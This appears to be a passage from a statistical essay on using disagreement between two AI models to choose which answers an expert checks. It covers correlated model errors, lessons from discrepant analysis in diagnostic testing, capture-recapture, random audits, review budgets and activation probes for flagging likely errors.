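|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | rises to 60% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| None | stays at 30% | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| At most 1% wrong | rises to 60% | 28% | 71% | 98% |
| At most 1% wrong | stays at 30% | 28% | 95% | 98% |
| 80% of errors removed | rises to 60% | 57% | 43% | 33% |
| 80% of errors removed | stays at 30% | 57% | 63% | 65% |

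Only the last two rows move in opposite directions. However, a rise to less than 60% is enough to reverse the trend. If the 1% models repeat more than about 34% of each other's errors, the expert can skip less of the list than with the 10% models.

If shared errors make up a growing fraction of all errors as models improve, individual errors are falling faster than shared ones. In the example, errors that only the released model makes fall from 700 to 40, while shared errors fall from 300 to 60. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, also assumes that this fraction grows, and says that a constant fraction would refute it. As evidence, it mainly cites studies of whether stronger models make more similar errors.

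### Similar mistakes among open models

The best known of these studies is by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They needed a measure of similarity that accuracy alone would not inflate. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. An older measure, error consistency, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

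(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA has the same form as error consistency but differs in two ways. It counts only matching answers as agreement, whereas error consistency also counts two different wrong answers. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options count as fairly similar. To find the observed agreement, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds the products and averages over the questions. The chance agreement is the agreement expected if each model kept its average accuracy and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement.

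CAPA also works with the chosen answers alone. On yes/no items, leaving aside harmless disputes, the invented 10% models agree on 86% of items against 82% by chance, so their CAPA is 4/18, or 0.22. The 1% models have a CAPA of 0.60. With two options and equal error rates, this version of CAPA equals the error correlation ρ, and

repeated share = e + CAPA × (1 − e)

Goel and colleagues examined how 130 models from a public leaderboard answered MMLU-Pro and 23 multiple-choice tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had clearly higher CAPA. The trend appeared in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks, which had at most 250 questions each.

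They also checked whether harder questions could be the cause, but CAPA rose only slightly on the hardest ones. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests), perhaps because developers use similar data for this step. Architecture seemed to matter less. A Falcon model with the common transformer architecture had a CAPA of 0.02 to 0.04 with base models from two other developers, and about 0.16 to 0.17 once all the models were instruction-tuned.

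Similarity does not rise with accuracy under every measure. Error consistency also rose with accuracy, but the distance between the models' probability distributions showed no trend and varied widely. That distance is a weaker test because it does not adjust for accuracy.

A larger problem for the review rule is that CAPA can rise without the repeated share rising. Weak models make so many errors that they repeat many of each other's by chance, and CAPA subtracts these chance matches. In an invented example with yes/no items, two models that err half the time and have a CAPA of 0.1 repeat 55% of each other's errors, while two better models that err 10% of the time and have a CAPA of 0.4 repeat only 46%. Chance matches are rarer with ten options, so this objection is weaker for the MMLU-Pro trend. Still, many of these models had error rates far from those in the three generations. Llama 3.1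 70B, one of the larger ones, answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly in one of the study's tests.

The same study found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. If the expert is replaced with a model similar to the released one, that model is likely to approve the mistakes they share.

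### Evidence from newer models

The two-choice judging test by Hossain and colleagues is the most useful one with recent models. They gave weaker and stronger judges the same 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard set. The table's error rates and correlations come from their test, and the last three columns follow from the formulas above.

| Judges | Error rate | Error correlation | Repeated share | Shared error rate | Items skipped if 80% of errors must go |
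|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 34% | 0.20 | 47% | 16% | 27% |
| Three Gemini models | 13% | 0.42 | 50% | 6% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 8% | 0.56 | 60% | 5% | 31% |

The correlation almost triples from the weakest judges to the strongest and stays close to the values the invented example implies for yes/no items (0.22, 0.43 and 0.60). But the repeated share rises only from 47% to 60%, because the weak judges already coincided often by chance. Under the 80% standard, the expert could skip slightly more of the list with the strongest judges than with the weakest. The 95% interval for the strongest judges' correlation, 0.42 to 0.68, is consistent with skipping anywhere from about 27% to 39% of the list, so these data don't clearly show that the part the expert can skip shrinks as judges improve.

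On a second set of 300 pairs about safe replies, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges erred 29% of the time and the small models 35%. Their correlations were 0.60 and 0.29, respectively. The strong models' correlation was about twice as high, but their measured accuracy was only slightly better, so accuracy cannot fully explain the difference. The strong models may agree with one another about what is safe and differ from the people who wrote the labels.

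Difficulty doesn't explain the strong judges' similarity either, at least when it is measured using weaker models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each RewardBench pair was for the open-weight judges, the average correlation between leading models barely changed. They also trained three small models further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and their correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. So this kind of training doesn't by itself produce the similarity seen among leading models, though the experiment was far smaller than a developer's full training.

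How similar two models' errors are may also depend more on their capability than on their developer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared a few judges on the same evidence. A Gemma judge and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had the most similar errors of any two models, more similar than two Qwen models of different sizes. The researchers had expected a judge from another model family to make different errors. The result fits the higher match rates between accurate models that Kim and colleagues reported, but the test involved too few models to establish a trend.

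Chen's results suggest that errors shared by every model make up a larger fraction of the remaining errors when errors are rare. On the mix of easier tests, the best of 15 models was wrong on 7.7% of questions, and every model was wrong on 3.3%, which is 43% of the best model's errors. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the best model was wrong on 15% and every model on 3.0%, which is 20% of the best model's errors. This comparison is between different tests rather than successive generations of models, and the counts are small (16 and 6 joint failures). The models may also have given different wrong answers to the same question, which the review rule would catch.

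*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. It used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so nothing else about the model changed. Each model answered every question eight times. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, the match rate rose from 61% to 74% on GPQA and from 30% to 49% on MATH-500. The share of questions that the models got right less than half the time also fell, from 37% to 14% on average.

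This is the pattern of fewer but more similar errors assumed for the three generations. Accuracy does not explain the higher match rate, which also rose in all nine usable comparisons limited to questions that both modes got wrong. But Althoubi compared each model only with itself. Reasoning could make two models each settle on a different wrong answer, and they would then disagree.

Other recent studies found substantial overlap in models' errors but didn't test for a trend. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations in correctness of 0.38 to 0.65. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasts are probabilities, so those correlations can't be converted into a shared error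 rate for questions with one right answer.

Models that often disagree can still share most of their errors. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of models disagree on 16% to 76% of MMLU-Pro questions, and that even models with nearly equal scores differ substantially. If two models each err on 20% of items and disagree on 16%, they could still give the same wrong answer on 12%, which is 60% of each model's errors.

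The choice of models to pair can also matter. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares 38 models on ten tests and subtracts the agreement expected from each question's most tempting wrong answers. It measures how similar two models' writing is by how well their texts compress together. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth. The link was weak, but it had the same direction on all ten tests after adjusting for accuracy. An organisation could therefore partly offset a rise in the share of errors its second model repeats by choosing one that writes less like the first.

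### How wrong answer keys imitate convergence

Faulty answer keys could produce much of this trend even if models were not becoming more alike. When the key is wrong, two right answers look like a shared error. The number of such cases stays constant as real errors disappear, so they make up a growing share of the total.

Suppose that models in every generation repeat 30% of each other's errors, but the answer key is wrong on 1% of items. For the 10% models, a test would show errors on about 11% of items and shared errors on 4%, so the apparent repeated share would be 36%. For the 3% and 1% models, it would be 48% and 65%. This rise is close to the one assumed for the three generations, but here it comes entirely from errors in the key.

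Hossain and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to label errors by randomly flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels, and the average correlation only moved from 0.21 to 0.23. But they used small models that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, where a few bad labels hardly matter. The same number of bad labels would matter far more for judges that are wrong on 8% of pairs. A convincing test of convergence at low error rates needs experts to check the answer key on every item where the models agree with each other but not with the key.

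### Competition mathematics

Competition mathematics provides the clearest evidence against a steady rise in shared errors. The four models in Liu's study never all gave the same wrong answer on AIME. On MATH-500, their most common answer was wrong on 4.4% of problems, but all four gave the same wrong answer on only 0.4%, or about one in eleven of those errors.

Althoubi's results suggest the same for AIME. Even with reasoning on, two wrong answers from the same model matched only 19% to 26% of the time. If two models repeat less than 20% of each other's errors, more than 80% of those errors are in the disputed answers, and the expert can meet the 80% standard by reviewing only those answers. The savings would then keep growing as models improve.

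Asking for a number without offering options can keep shared errors rare, as on MATH-500 and AIME, but it doesn't always do so. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test in the same format, the most common answer of Liu's four models was wrong on only 2.7% of problems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 1.4%. About half of the remaining errors were therefore unanimous. Faulty or ambiguous problems could account for some of these, since the models make few genuine errors on this test.

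### Time spent on the remaining disputes

The assumption that a disputed item costs $50, then $100, then $200 has the least support. No published study seems to have compared how long experts spend on the disputes left by older models and by newer ones. Of the few small studies of experts' time on doubtful items, some found that these items take longer and others found that they take less time.

There is indirect evidence that disputes concentrate on hard questions. Liu also tested a procedure in which two models answer first and all four answer only if those two disagree. This sent 3% of GSM8K problems to the full panel, compared with 60% to 70% of AIME and GPQA questions. But a question that is hard for models doesn't necessarily take an expert long to review, because the expert may know the relevant fact or be able to check a proposed solution quickly.

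Harmless disputes also make up a larger share of the expert's cases as models improve. In the invented example, they grow from 7% with the 10% models to 56% with the 1% models. Some take seconds to resolve, such as two ways of writing the same date. Others could take longer than an ordinary error, because the expert has to establish that an ambiguous question allows both answers. If harmless disputes always cost $50 each to review and only the rest rise to $200, reviewing the 1% models' disputes costs $21,000 instead of $36,000, or $525 instead of $900 per corrected error.

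## Estimating the errors among agreed answers

Even if experts settle every disputed item correctly, they don't learn how many errors remain among the agreed ones. In the medical example, a doctor would give the same verdicts on the 64 disputed questions whether all 257 agreed answers were right or 100 of them were wrong. R1's error rate would be 3.4% in the first case and 34.6% in the second.

Reviewing more disputed answers gives a more precise measure only of the errors that cause disputes. Estimating the shared error rate (s) requires either assuming something about how the models' errors overlap or checking some of the agreed answers.

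### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

Laboratories faced the same problem in the 1990s. New DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, could find cases that the established method, cell culture, missed. When researchers compared a new test with culture, these correct detections counted as false alarms. Many researchers therefore ran a further test only on specimens where the two methods disagreed, corrected the patients' recorded status, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. They called this discrepant analysis.

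Hadgu (1996) objected in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* that discrepant analysis overstates both sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative). The bias remains even if a perfect test resolves every disagreement.

An invented example shows how this happens to sensitivity. Of 1,000 people, 100 have the infection, and neither test ever gives a false positive.

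| Result | Infected people |
|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 65 |
| Only the new test positive | 15 |
| Only culture positive | 5 |
| Both tests negative | 15 |

The new test finds 80 of the 100 infected people. A perfect third test then confirms the infection in all 20 people with conflicting results. The researchers don't retest the 15 infected people whom both tests missed, because their results agreed. They therefore know of only 85 infected people, and the new test found 80 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% instead of the true 80%.

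Shared misses can be more common than that. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, cite a cancer-screening trial in which both tests missed 81 of 335 cancers. The usual year of follow-up didn't reveal those 81 either, and the researchers found them only because they had planned a longer follow-up. Without the extra time, a test that found half of all the cancers would have appeared to find about two thirds.

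Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that using culture alone as the standard was biased too, and Green, Black and Johnson compared the two biases. In the invented example, the defenders would be right about specificity. Culture alone would class 930 people as uninfected, and the new test is positive for 15 of them, so its specificity would appear to be 98.4% although it never gives a false alarm. Discrepant analysis gives the correct 100%. But it doesn't correct the estimate of sensitivity. Using culture alone would give an estimate of 93%, already far above the true 80%.

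Hadgu, in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the defence even for specificity, using a typical published example in which the method substantially overstated both sensitivity and specificity. Hadgu also argued that, on principle, a new test should play no part in deciding who is ill, whereas in discrepant analysis its results help determine which patients get another test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sided with the critics. In its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the FDA told researchers not to calculate accuracy from results revised in this way. It knew of no scientifically valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the conflicting results, even with a perfect reference standard. An unbiased estimate also requires checking at least some of the subjects on whom the tests agreed. Repeating either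 of the original tests on the conflicting specimens gives no useful information about accuracy.

A team makes the same mistake if it has an expert settle the disputed items and then uses the finished list as an answer key for its models. In the medical example, R1 would score 96.6% instead of 92.5%, and o1 pro 82.9% instead of 78.8%. The FDA adds that resolving conflicts can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. That is slightly too strict for a list like this one, because the 13 shared errors count equally against both models, so the doctor's verdicts correctly show that R1 made 44 fewer errors. But the verdicts give the wrong ratio, since o1 pro appears to err five times as often as R1 when the true figure is 2.8.

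Reclassifying conflicting results can change a test's measured performance by several percentage points. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test for 22 respiratory targets with an established one. A third test, used on the 86 conflicting results, matched the new test in 55 cases and the established one in 31. For rhinoviruses and enteroviruses, the new test was positive for 172 of the 188 newly collected specimens that were positive on the established test, or 91.5%. Reclassifying the conflicts according to the third test would have raised this to 174 of 177, or 98.3%.

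Tai and colleagues kept the 91.5% figure because they had used the third test only on conflicting specimens, and so did not treat it as a standard that could show which of the original tests was wrong. The higher figure would have favoured the new test, whose manufacturer had funded the study and employed four of the study's authors.

### Assuming that errors are independent

The cheapest estimate of the shared errors assumes that the models err independently. R1's ratio of wrong to right answers is then the same whether o1 pro is right or wrong, which gives

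both wrong = only A wrong × only B wrong / both right

The doctor found that R1 alone was wrong on 9 questions and o1 pro alone on 53. The number that both models got right is unknown, but if shared errors are rare, it is close to 257, the number of agreed questions. The formula therefore gives 9 × 53 / 257, or about 2, as the number of questions that both models got wrong. The doctor had already found two of these among the disputed questions, so the estimate leaves no errors among the agreed answers, when there were actually 13.

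The earlier estimate of five joint failures assumed that the models err independently, and it used each model's full error count, which can be known only from the answer key. The doctor reviews only the answers on which the models disagree, so error counts based on the doctor's verdicts alone omit the shared errors, which lowers the estimate further.

One could instead assume that the models' errors are somewhat dependent. If the odds that R1 errs are four times as high when o1 pro errs as when it is correct, the same verdicts imply about 6 shared errors. If the odds are eight times as high, they imply about 14. The true ratio was 7.7, but the disputed questions give no evidence of this. Using a ratio from an earlier labelled test of the same models would be better than assuming independence, though the estimate would then depend mostly on how similar that test was.

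### Capture–recapture

Ecologists use the same formula to count animals. They catch a batch, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch probably contained about half of the population.

The method also works for defects. Suppose one inspector finds 30 defects in a program and another finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The first inspector found 18 of the second one's 24 defects, or 75%, so the first list probably contains about 75% of all the defects, which puts the total at about 40. The two lists together contain 36 different defects, so both inspectors presumably missed about four. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) note in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* that this approach is common in software testing. One inspector's list wouldn't be enough, because a short list could mean either few defects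 or poor detection.

In a list of model answers, a right answer corresponds to a capture, and an error that both models share corresponds to an animal that was never caught. Estimating the shared errors is harder than estimating the uncaught animals because an ecologist can see which animals were caught both times, but agreement alone doesn't show whether both models were right or both were wrong.

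Capture–recapture also assumes independence, and it gives too low a total if some defects are harder to find than others. In an invented example, a program has 40 obvious defects that each inspector finds 90% of the time and 40 subtle ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each inspector finds 40 defects, and about 33 are on both lists. The formula puts the total at 40 × 40 / 32.8, or about 49. The two lists already contain about 47 different defects, so the estimate leaves fewer than two that both inspectors missed, when the actual number is about 33. The estimate is too low because the inspectors tend to find the same easy defects, which increases the overlap, and a larger overlap lowers the estimated total.

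Language models' errors have the same kind of positive correlation, so a capture–recapture estimate of s will usually be too low as well.

### Inferring accuracy from three or more models

Platanios and colleagues' method needs no expert verdicts at all if three models err independently and do better than chance. On yes/no items, two independent models with error rates e₁ and e₂ agree at a rate A₁₂ that satisfies

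2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three models form three pairs, which gives three equations for three error rates. Solving for the first model gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

The result can be far off if the errors are correlated. Suppose three hypothetical models each err on 10% of items, with the error correlation of 0.47 that Liu measured. Each pair would agree on 90.5% of items, compared with 82% if their errors were independent. The formula then gives each model an error rate of 5% instead of 10%, and each pair a shared error rate of 0.25% instead of 5.2%. Among 10,000 items, that is 25 expected shared errors instead of 523.

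The agreement rates can't reveal the mistake, because three independent models with 5% error rates would agree exactly as often. Platanios and colleagues also have a version of their method for dependent errors, which finds the error rates that make the models as close to independent as the data allow, but here it would also estimate 5%. Adding a fourth model provides more agreement rates, which can show that the errors aren't independent but not which kind of dependence to assume instead. FDA raises this problem with statistical models that infer accuracy from patterns of test results. Different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates, so FDA recommends reporting a range of results under several sets of assumptions.

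Klarkowski, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *Variation in Specificity of HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests over Place and Time*, applied such a model to data from 106,035 people in ten countries. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières had given each person two rapid HIV tests, with no reference laboratory to establish who was infected. Two tests can give four combinations of results, whose shares add up to 1, so the data from each place and month supply only three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the share of people infected, and the sensitivity and specificity of both tests. The researchers therefore added prior estimates centred on 99% for sensitivity and specificity, and assumed a link between the two.

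Their formula also treats the tests as independent once a person's true status is known. The researchers suspected that antibodies unrelated to HIV caused false positives. If the same antibodies triggered both tests in an uninfected person, the tests would share an error, as AI models can, and the formula would probably count that person as infected.

Their estimates also varied with place and time. The Unigold test performed well in Myanmar, but its estimated specificity was below 93% at several Ethiopian sites. A low error rate among last month's agreed answers is therefore only weak evidence of a low error rate for a new kind of document or group of patients.

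Corrada-Emmanuel's purely logical approach needs no assumptions about dependence, but it can't set a useful upper limit on shared errors.

### Checking a random sample

An audit sample, in which an expert checks agreed items drawn at random, requires no assumption about how errors overlap. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, used a random sample to remove the need for that assumption in capture–recapture. They estimated how many breast cancer patients in an Atlanta registry had had a recurrence. Existing reports identified some recurrences but missed an unknown number. Trained staff reviewed the medical records of 200 patients drawn at random. Each recurrence that only this review revealed represented several others among patients outside the sample.

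The corresponding estimate for a list of answers is

errors of the released model = errors found in disputed items + errors found in the audit / share of agreed items audited

If the doctor in the medical example also checked 60 of the 257 agreed questions, this audit would reveal three errors on average. Dividing three by 60/257, the fraction checked, gives an estimate of about 13 errors among the agreed questions. Adding the 11 corrections from the disputed questions gives 24, which is R1's true total. But a single audit could easily find one error or six, which would make the estimate for the agreed questions about 4 or 26.

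The audit also estimates the agreed-item error rate directly. If the expert finds k errors in n sampled items, r is about k / n and s is about (k / n) × (1 − d). The sample has to be random. Choosing answers that look suspicious may uncover more errors, but the share found wrong then no longer estimates r.

An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a share r of the agreed answers is wrong, the chance that n random checks all find right answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper 95% limit on r after n checks without an error, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Showing that r is below 0.5% therefore takes about 600 checks, and below 0.05% about 6,000. Each error found raises the number of checks needed.

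| Errors found | Upper 95% limit on r | Checks needed for a limit of 0.5% | Checks needed for a limit of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 600 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 950 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 1,260 | 12,600 |

An organisation should decide on its sample size in advance. If it keeps adding checks until the limit looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The true error rate must also be well below the limit for the audit to have a good chance of confirming that the limit is met. If r is 0.25%, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that 600 checked answers will contain no errors. Even at 0.05%, a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

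Short lists need fewer checks because the sample covers a larger share of them. If experts check 450 of 1,000 agreed answers and find no errors, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, five or more wrong answers in the full list.

These calculations assume that the expert is always right, which matters a lot when errors are rare. An expert who wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers will report about six false errors in 600 checks, compared with about three real errors expected if r is 0.5%. A second expert can check each reported error and remove most of these false alarms. Errors that the expert overlooks are harder to deal with, and an expert who knows that two models agreed on an answer may be inclined to accept it. Mixing the agreed answers with disputed ones, without telling the expert which are which, reduces that risk.

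### What an audit costs

The audit's cost depends on how low a limit the organisation wants to confirm, and barely on the length of the list. The table uses the invented 1% models, which disagree on 1.8% of items. It assumes that settling a disputed item costs $200 and checking an agreed one costs $50. Because the lists are finite, the last row needs fewer than 6,000 checks, about 4,400 for the shorter list and 5,700 for the longer one.

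| | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Settling all disputed items | $36,000 | $360,000 |
| Audit of 600 items (limit of 0.5%) | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Audit for a limit of 0.05% | $220,000 | $285,000 |

For the shorter list, confirming the 0.5% limit takes nearly as much expert work as settling every dispute, and confirming 0.05% takes about six times as much. For the longer list, confirming the 0.5% limit adds only 8% to the work of settling the disputes.

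These models would probably fail both audits, because their agreed answers are wrong 0.6% of the time. In 600 checks the expert would find about four errors, which gives an estimate of 0.7%, with a 95% interval of 0.26% to 1.7%. On the shorter list, that interval corresponds to between 25 and 167 wrong answers among those that both models gave, and the actual number is 60. The $30,000 also covers correcting the four errors, but each correction costs $7,500, compared with $900 in the disputed items. A random audit is therefore mainly useful for finding out whether the agreed answers are good enough to release.

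### Discarded documents and agreed labels

Lawyers use a similar audit when software helps them find the documents relevant to a lawsuit. Nobody reads most of the documents the software discards, so a lawyer reads a random sample of them. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. In an invented example, software discards 100,000 documents, and a lawyer finds 15 relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 of them. The elusion rate is 1%, so the discarded pile contains about 1,000 relevant documents. If the search found 4,000 relevant documents, it found about 80% of the total, but if it found only 500, it missed about two thirds of them with the same elusion rate. Similarly, the 1% models' r is only 0.6%, but the agreed answers contain 60% of the released model's errors.

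In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test of reasoning about sound recordings and audited a sample of the labels on which two AI models agreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus each judged every step of a model's reasoning as right or wrong and gave the type of each error. If their labels differed, people reviewed the whole chain of reasoning. The researchers also drew 200 chains at random from those on which the models agreed completely, and two people checked each one independently.

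The two people agreed with each other on more than 95% of the positions of errors and more than 85% of the error types. Zhao and colleagues concluded that agreement between the models was a reliable signal. But estimating r requires comparing the people's verdicts with the models' labels, and these percentages only measure how often the people agreed with each other. They could be high even if both people agreed that many of the labels were wrong. Even if all 200 chains had been labelled correctly, the rule of three would only have shown that fewer than about 1.5% of the agreed chains contained a wrong label.

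### Planted errors

An organisation can test its expert by secretly replacing some right answers in the audit sample with wrong ones. Software engineers call this error seeding. Suppose that an expert notices 32 of 40 planted errors, or 80%, and finds four real errors among 600 other answers. If real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, there were probably about five, and the estimate of r rises from 0.67% to 0.83%. The correction is itself uncertain, since 32 out of 40 is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 65% to 90%. (These numbers are invented too.)

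Planted errors are often easier to notice than real ones. Someone who picks a wrong answer at random may choose one that no competent model would give, whereas errors that two models share tend to look plausible. An expert may therefore catch nearly all the planted errors and still miss many real ones. Past shared errors, such as the chemical energy that all four of Liu's models gave per mole instead of per gram, make better test cases. But they represent only the kinds of mistakes that somebody has already found.

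The organisation can test the models in a similar way, by adding questions with known answers to the list and counting how often both models give the same wrong answer. This gives a fair estimate of s only if the added questions are as difficult and as misleading as the rest. Trick questions would make s look too high, and routine questions with well-established answers would make it look too low. A random selection of the organisation's past questions, with carefully checked answers, would be more representative if the new list resembles the old ones.

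## Dividing a fixed review budget between disputed and agreed answers

An organisation with a fixed review budget has to choose between settling another dispute and checking another agreed answer. The next hour of expert time should go to the group of items with the highest value of

chance of correcting an error × harm avoided / cost of a review

The number of corrections per dollar can differ greatly between the two groups, as it does for the invented 1% models. The released answer is wrong on 22% of their disputed items, and each dispute costs $200 to settle, so $1,000 pays for five reviews, which yield about 1.1 corrections. Only 0.6% of their agreed answers are wrong, and each check costs $50, so $1,000 pays for 20 checks, which yield about 0.12 corrections. If every error does the same harm, the expert should settle the disputes first.

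The rule works best when the organisation uses the narrowest groups it can recognise. For instance, if the expert could skip the 100 harmless disputes among the 180, reviewing the other 80 would yield 2.5 corrections per $1,000.

The chance that the expert introduces an error has to be subtracted from the chance that they correct one. This matters most for agreed answers, because nearly all of them are already right. An expert who wrongly changed 0.6% of the right answers in this group would add about as many errors as a perfect check would remove.

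### When some errors do more harm

Suppose a wrong answer costs $2,000 on most items but $20,000 on a few, such as those about a contract's liability limits. If error rates and review costs are the same for both kinds of item, the order is as follows.

| Group | Corrections per $1,000 | Harm avoided per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed, $20,000 per error | 1.1 | $22,000 |
| Agreed, $20,000 per error | 0.12 | $2,400 |
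| Disputed, $2,000 per error | 1.1 | $2,200 |
| Agreed, $2,000 per error | 0.12 | $240 |

Because high-stakes errors do ten times as much harm, the agreed high-stakes items rank narrowly ahead of the ordinary disputed ones. Checking the last group costs more than it saves, and would save money only if an error cost more than about $8,000.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use nearly the same rule, but they split the chance of correcting an error into the chance that the answer is wrong and the chance that a reviewer can fix it. They tested it on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full rule both selected almost entirely wrong answers. But the available evidence contained a clear correction for about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared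 with about 102 of those selected by the full rule.

The second queue favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to fix, and left out every claim that overstated the scope of its evidence. It also left more harm when the researchers weighted errors by severity. They had inserted the errors themselves and assumed how easy each type was to fix, so the test provides little evidence about human reviewers. The scoring also doesn't count the benefit of withholding a wrong answer that nobody can correct, which may be the best response to a dangerous one.

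### What a random audit buys

The figure of 0.12 corrections depends on r, the error rate among agreed answers, which can't be measured by reviewing disputed answers. An audit of agreed answers can therefore be worth doing even if it corrects almost nothing, because its result may change how the organisation spends the rest of the budget.

Suppose the budget is $36,000, just enough to settle all 180 disputes, and every error does the same harm. The organisation expects r to be 0.6%, but it could be 10% if the list contains a kind of question that misleads both models. The organisation could settle every dispute, or it could spend $5,000 reviewing 100 random agreed answers and then put the remaining $31,000 into whichever group yields more corrections.

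| Errors corrected | If r is 0.6% | If r is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Settle every dispute | 40 | 40 |
| Audit first, then choose | 35 | 72 |

An audit of 100 answers would find, on average, fewer than one error if r is low and ten if it is high, so 100 checks are nearly always enough to tell which case applies. Proving that r is below 0.5% would take about 600 checks. The audit leads to five fewer corrections if r is low and 32 more if it is high, so it increases the expected number of corrections if the chance of the high rate is above about 13%.

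An audit is easier to justify if the organisation can raise its review budget after a bad result. If each error costs $2,000 and 10% of agreed answers are wrong, checking all of them would cost $491,000 and avoid nearly $2 million of harm. Even a one in 250 chance of an error rate that high would justify spending $5,000 on the audit.

*PairAudit* (2026) reports a similar gain on network attack data, where the decision was whether to adopt a new way of choosing cases for review. Auditing the new method first led to 1,097 corrections, compared with 863 when it was adopted without an audit. Both approaches had the same total budget, and the audit came out of it.

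The audit can find more errors if it checks more of the answers that look doubtful. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divides answers into up to five bands by the model's confidence and draws a random sample from each. The most precise split gives each band a number of checks proportional to its size times √(r(1 − r)), where r is the band's error rate.

Suppose, for example, that a tenth of the agreed answers look doubtful and 4.2% of those are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the rest. A third of the checks should then go to the doubtful tenth. With this split, 365 checks estimate r as precisely as 600 drawn from all the agreed answers, and they find 5.6 errors on average instead of 3.6. To calculate r, the organisation has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the agreed answers. If the doubts are unfounded, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

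### Reading a model's activations

A signal that marks some agreed answers as doubtful can also help choose which answers to review, but it must be strong. Reviewing the flagged answers would match the 1.1 corrections per $1,000 from reviewing disputed answers only if about 5.6% of them were wrong, nine times the average rate for agreed answers. A signal that flags 5% of the agreed answers would therefore have to catch about 45% of the shared errors.

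Gulati and Wunder tested how well two signals identify wrong answers when an expert can review 5% of one model's answers. Three open models solved mathematics problems, and each then judged its own solutions by answering yes or no. The first signal was the probability that the model gave to "yes". The second was a probe, a small neural network that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before the verdict to predict whether the solution is right. They trained the probe on thousands of solutions with known answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

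| Model and test | Error rate | Errors found using the model's verdict | Errors found using the probe | Share of the probe's flags that were wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 92% |
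| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | nearly 100% |

The probe found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the verdict did. Even where the gain is small, the probe can be close to the best possible result. When 27% of solutions are wrong, reviewing 5% of all solutions can find at most 18.5% of the errors, and the probe found 17.0%.

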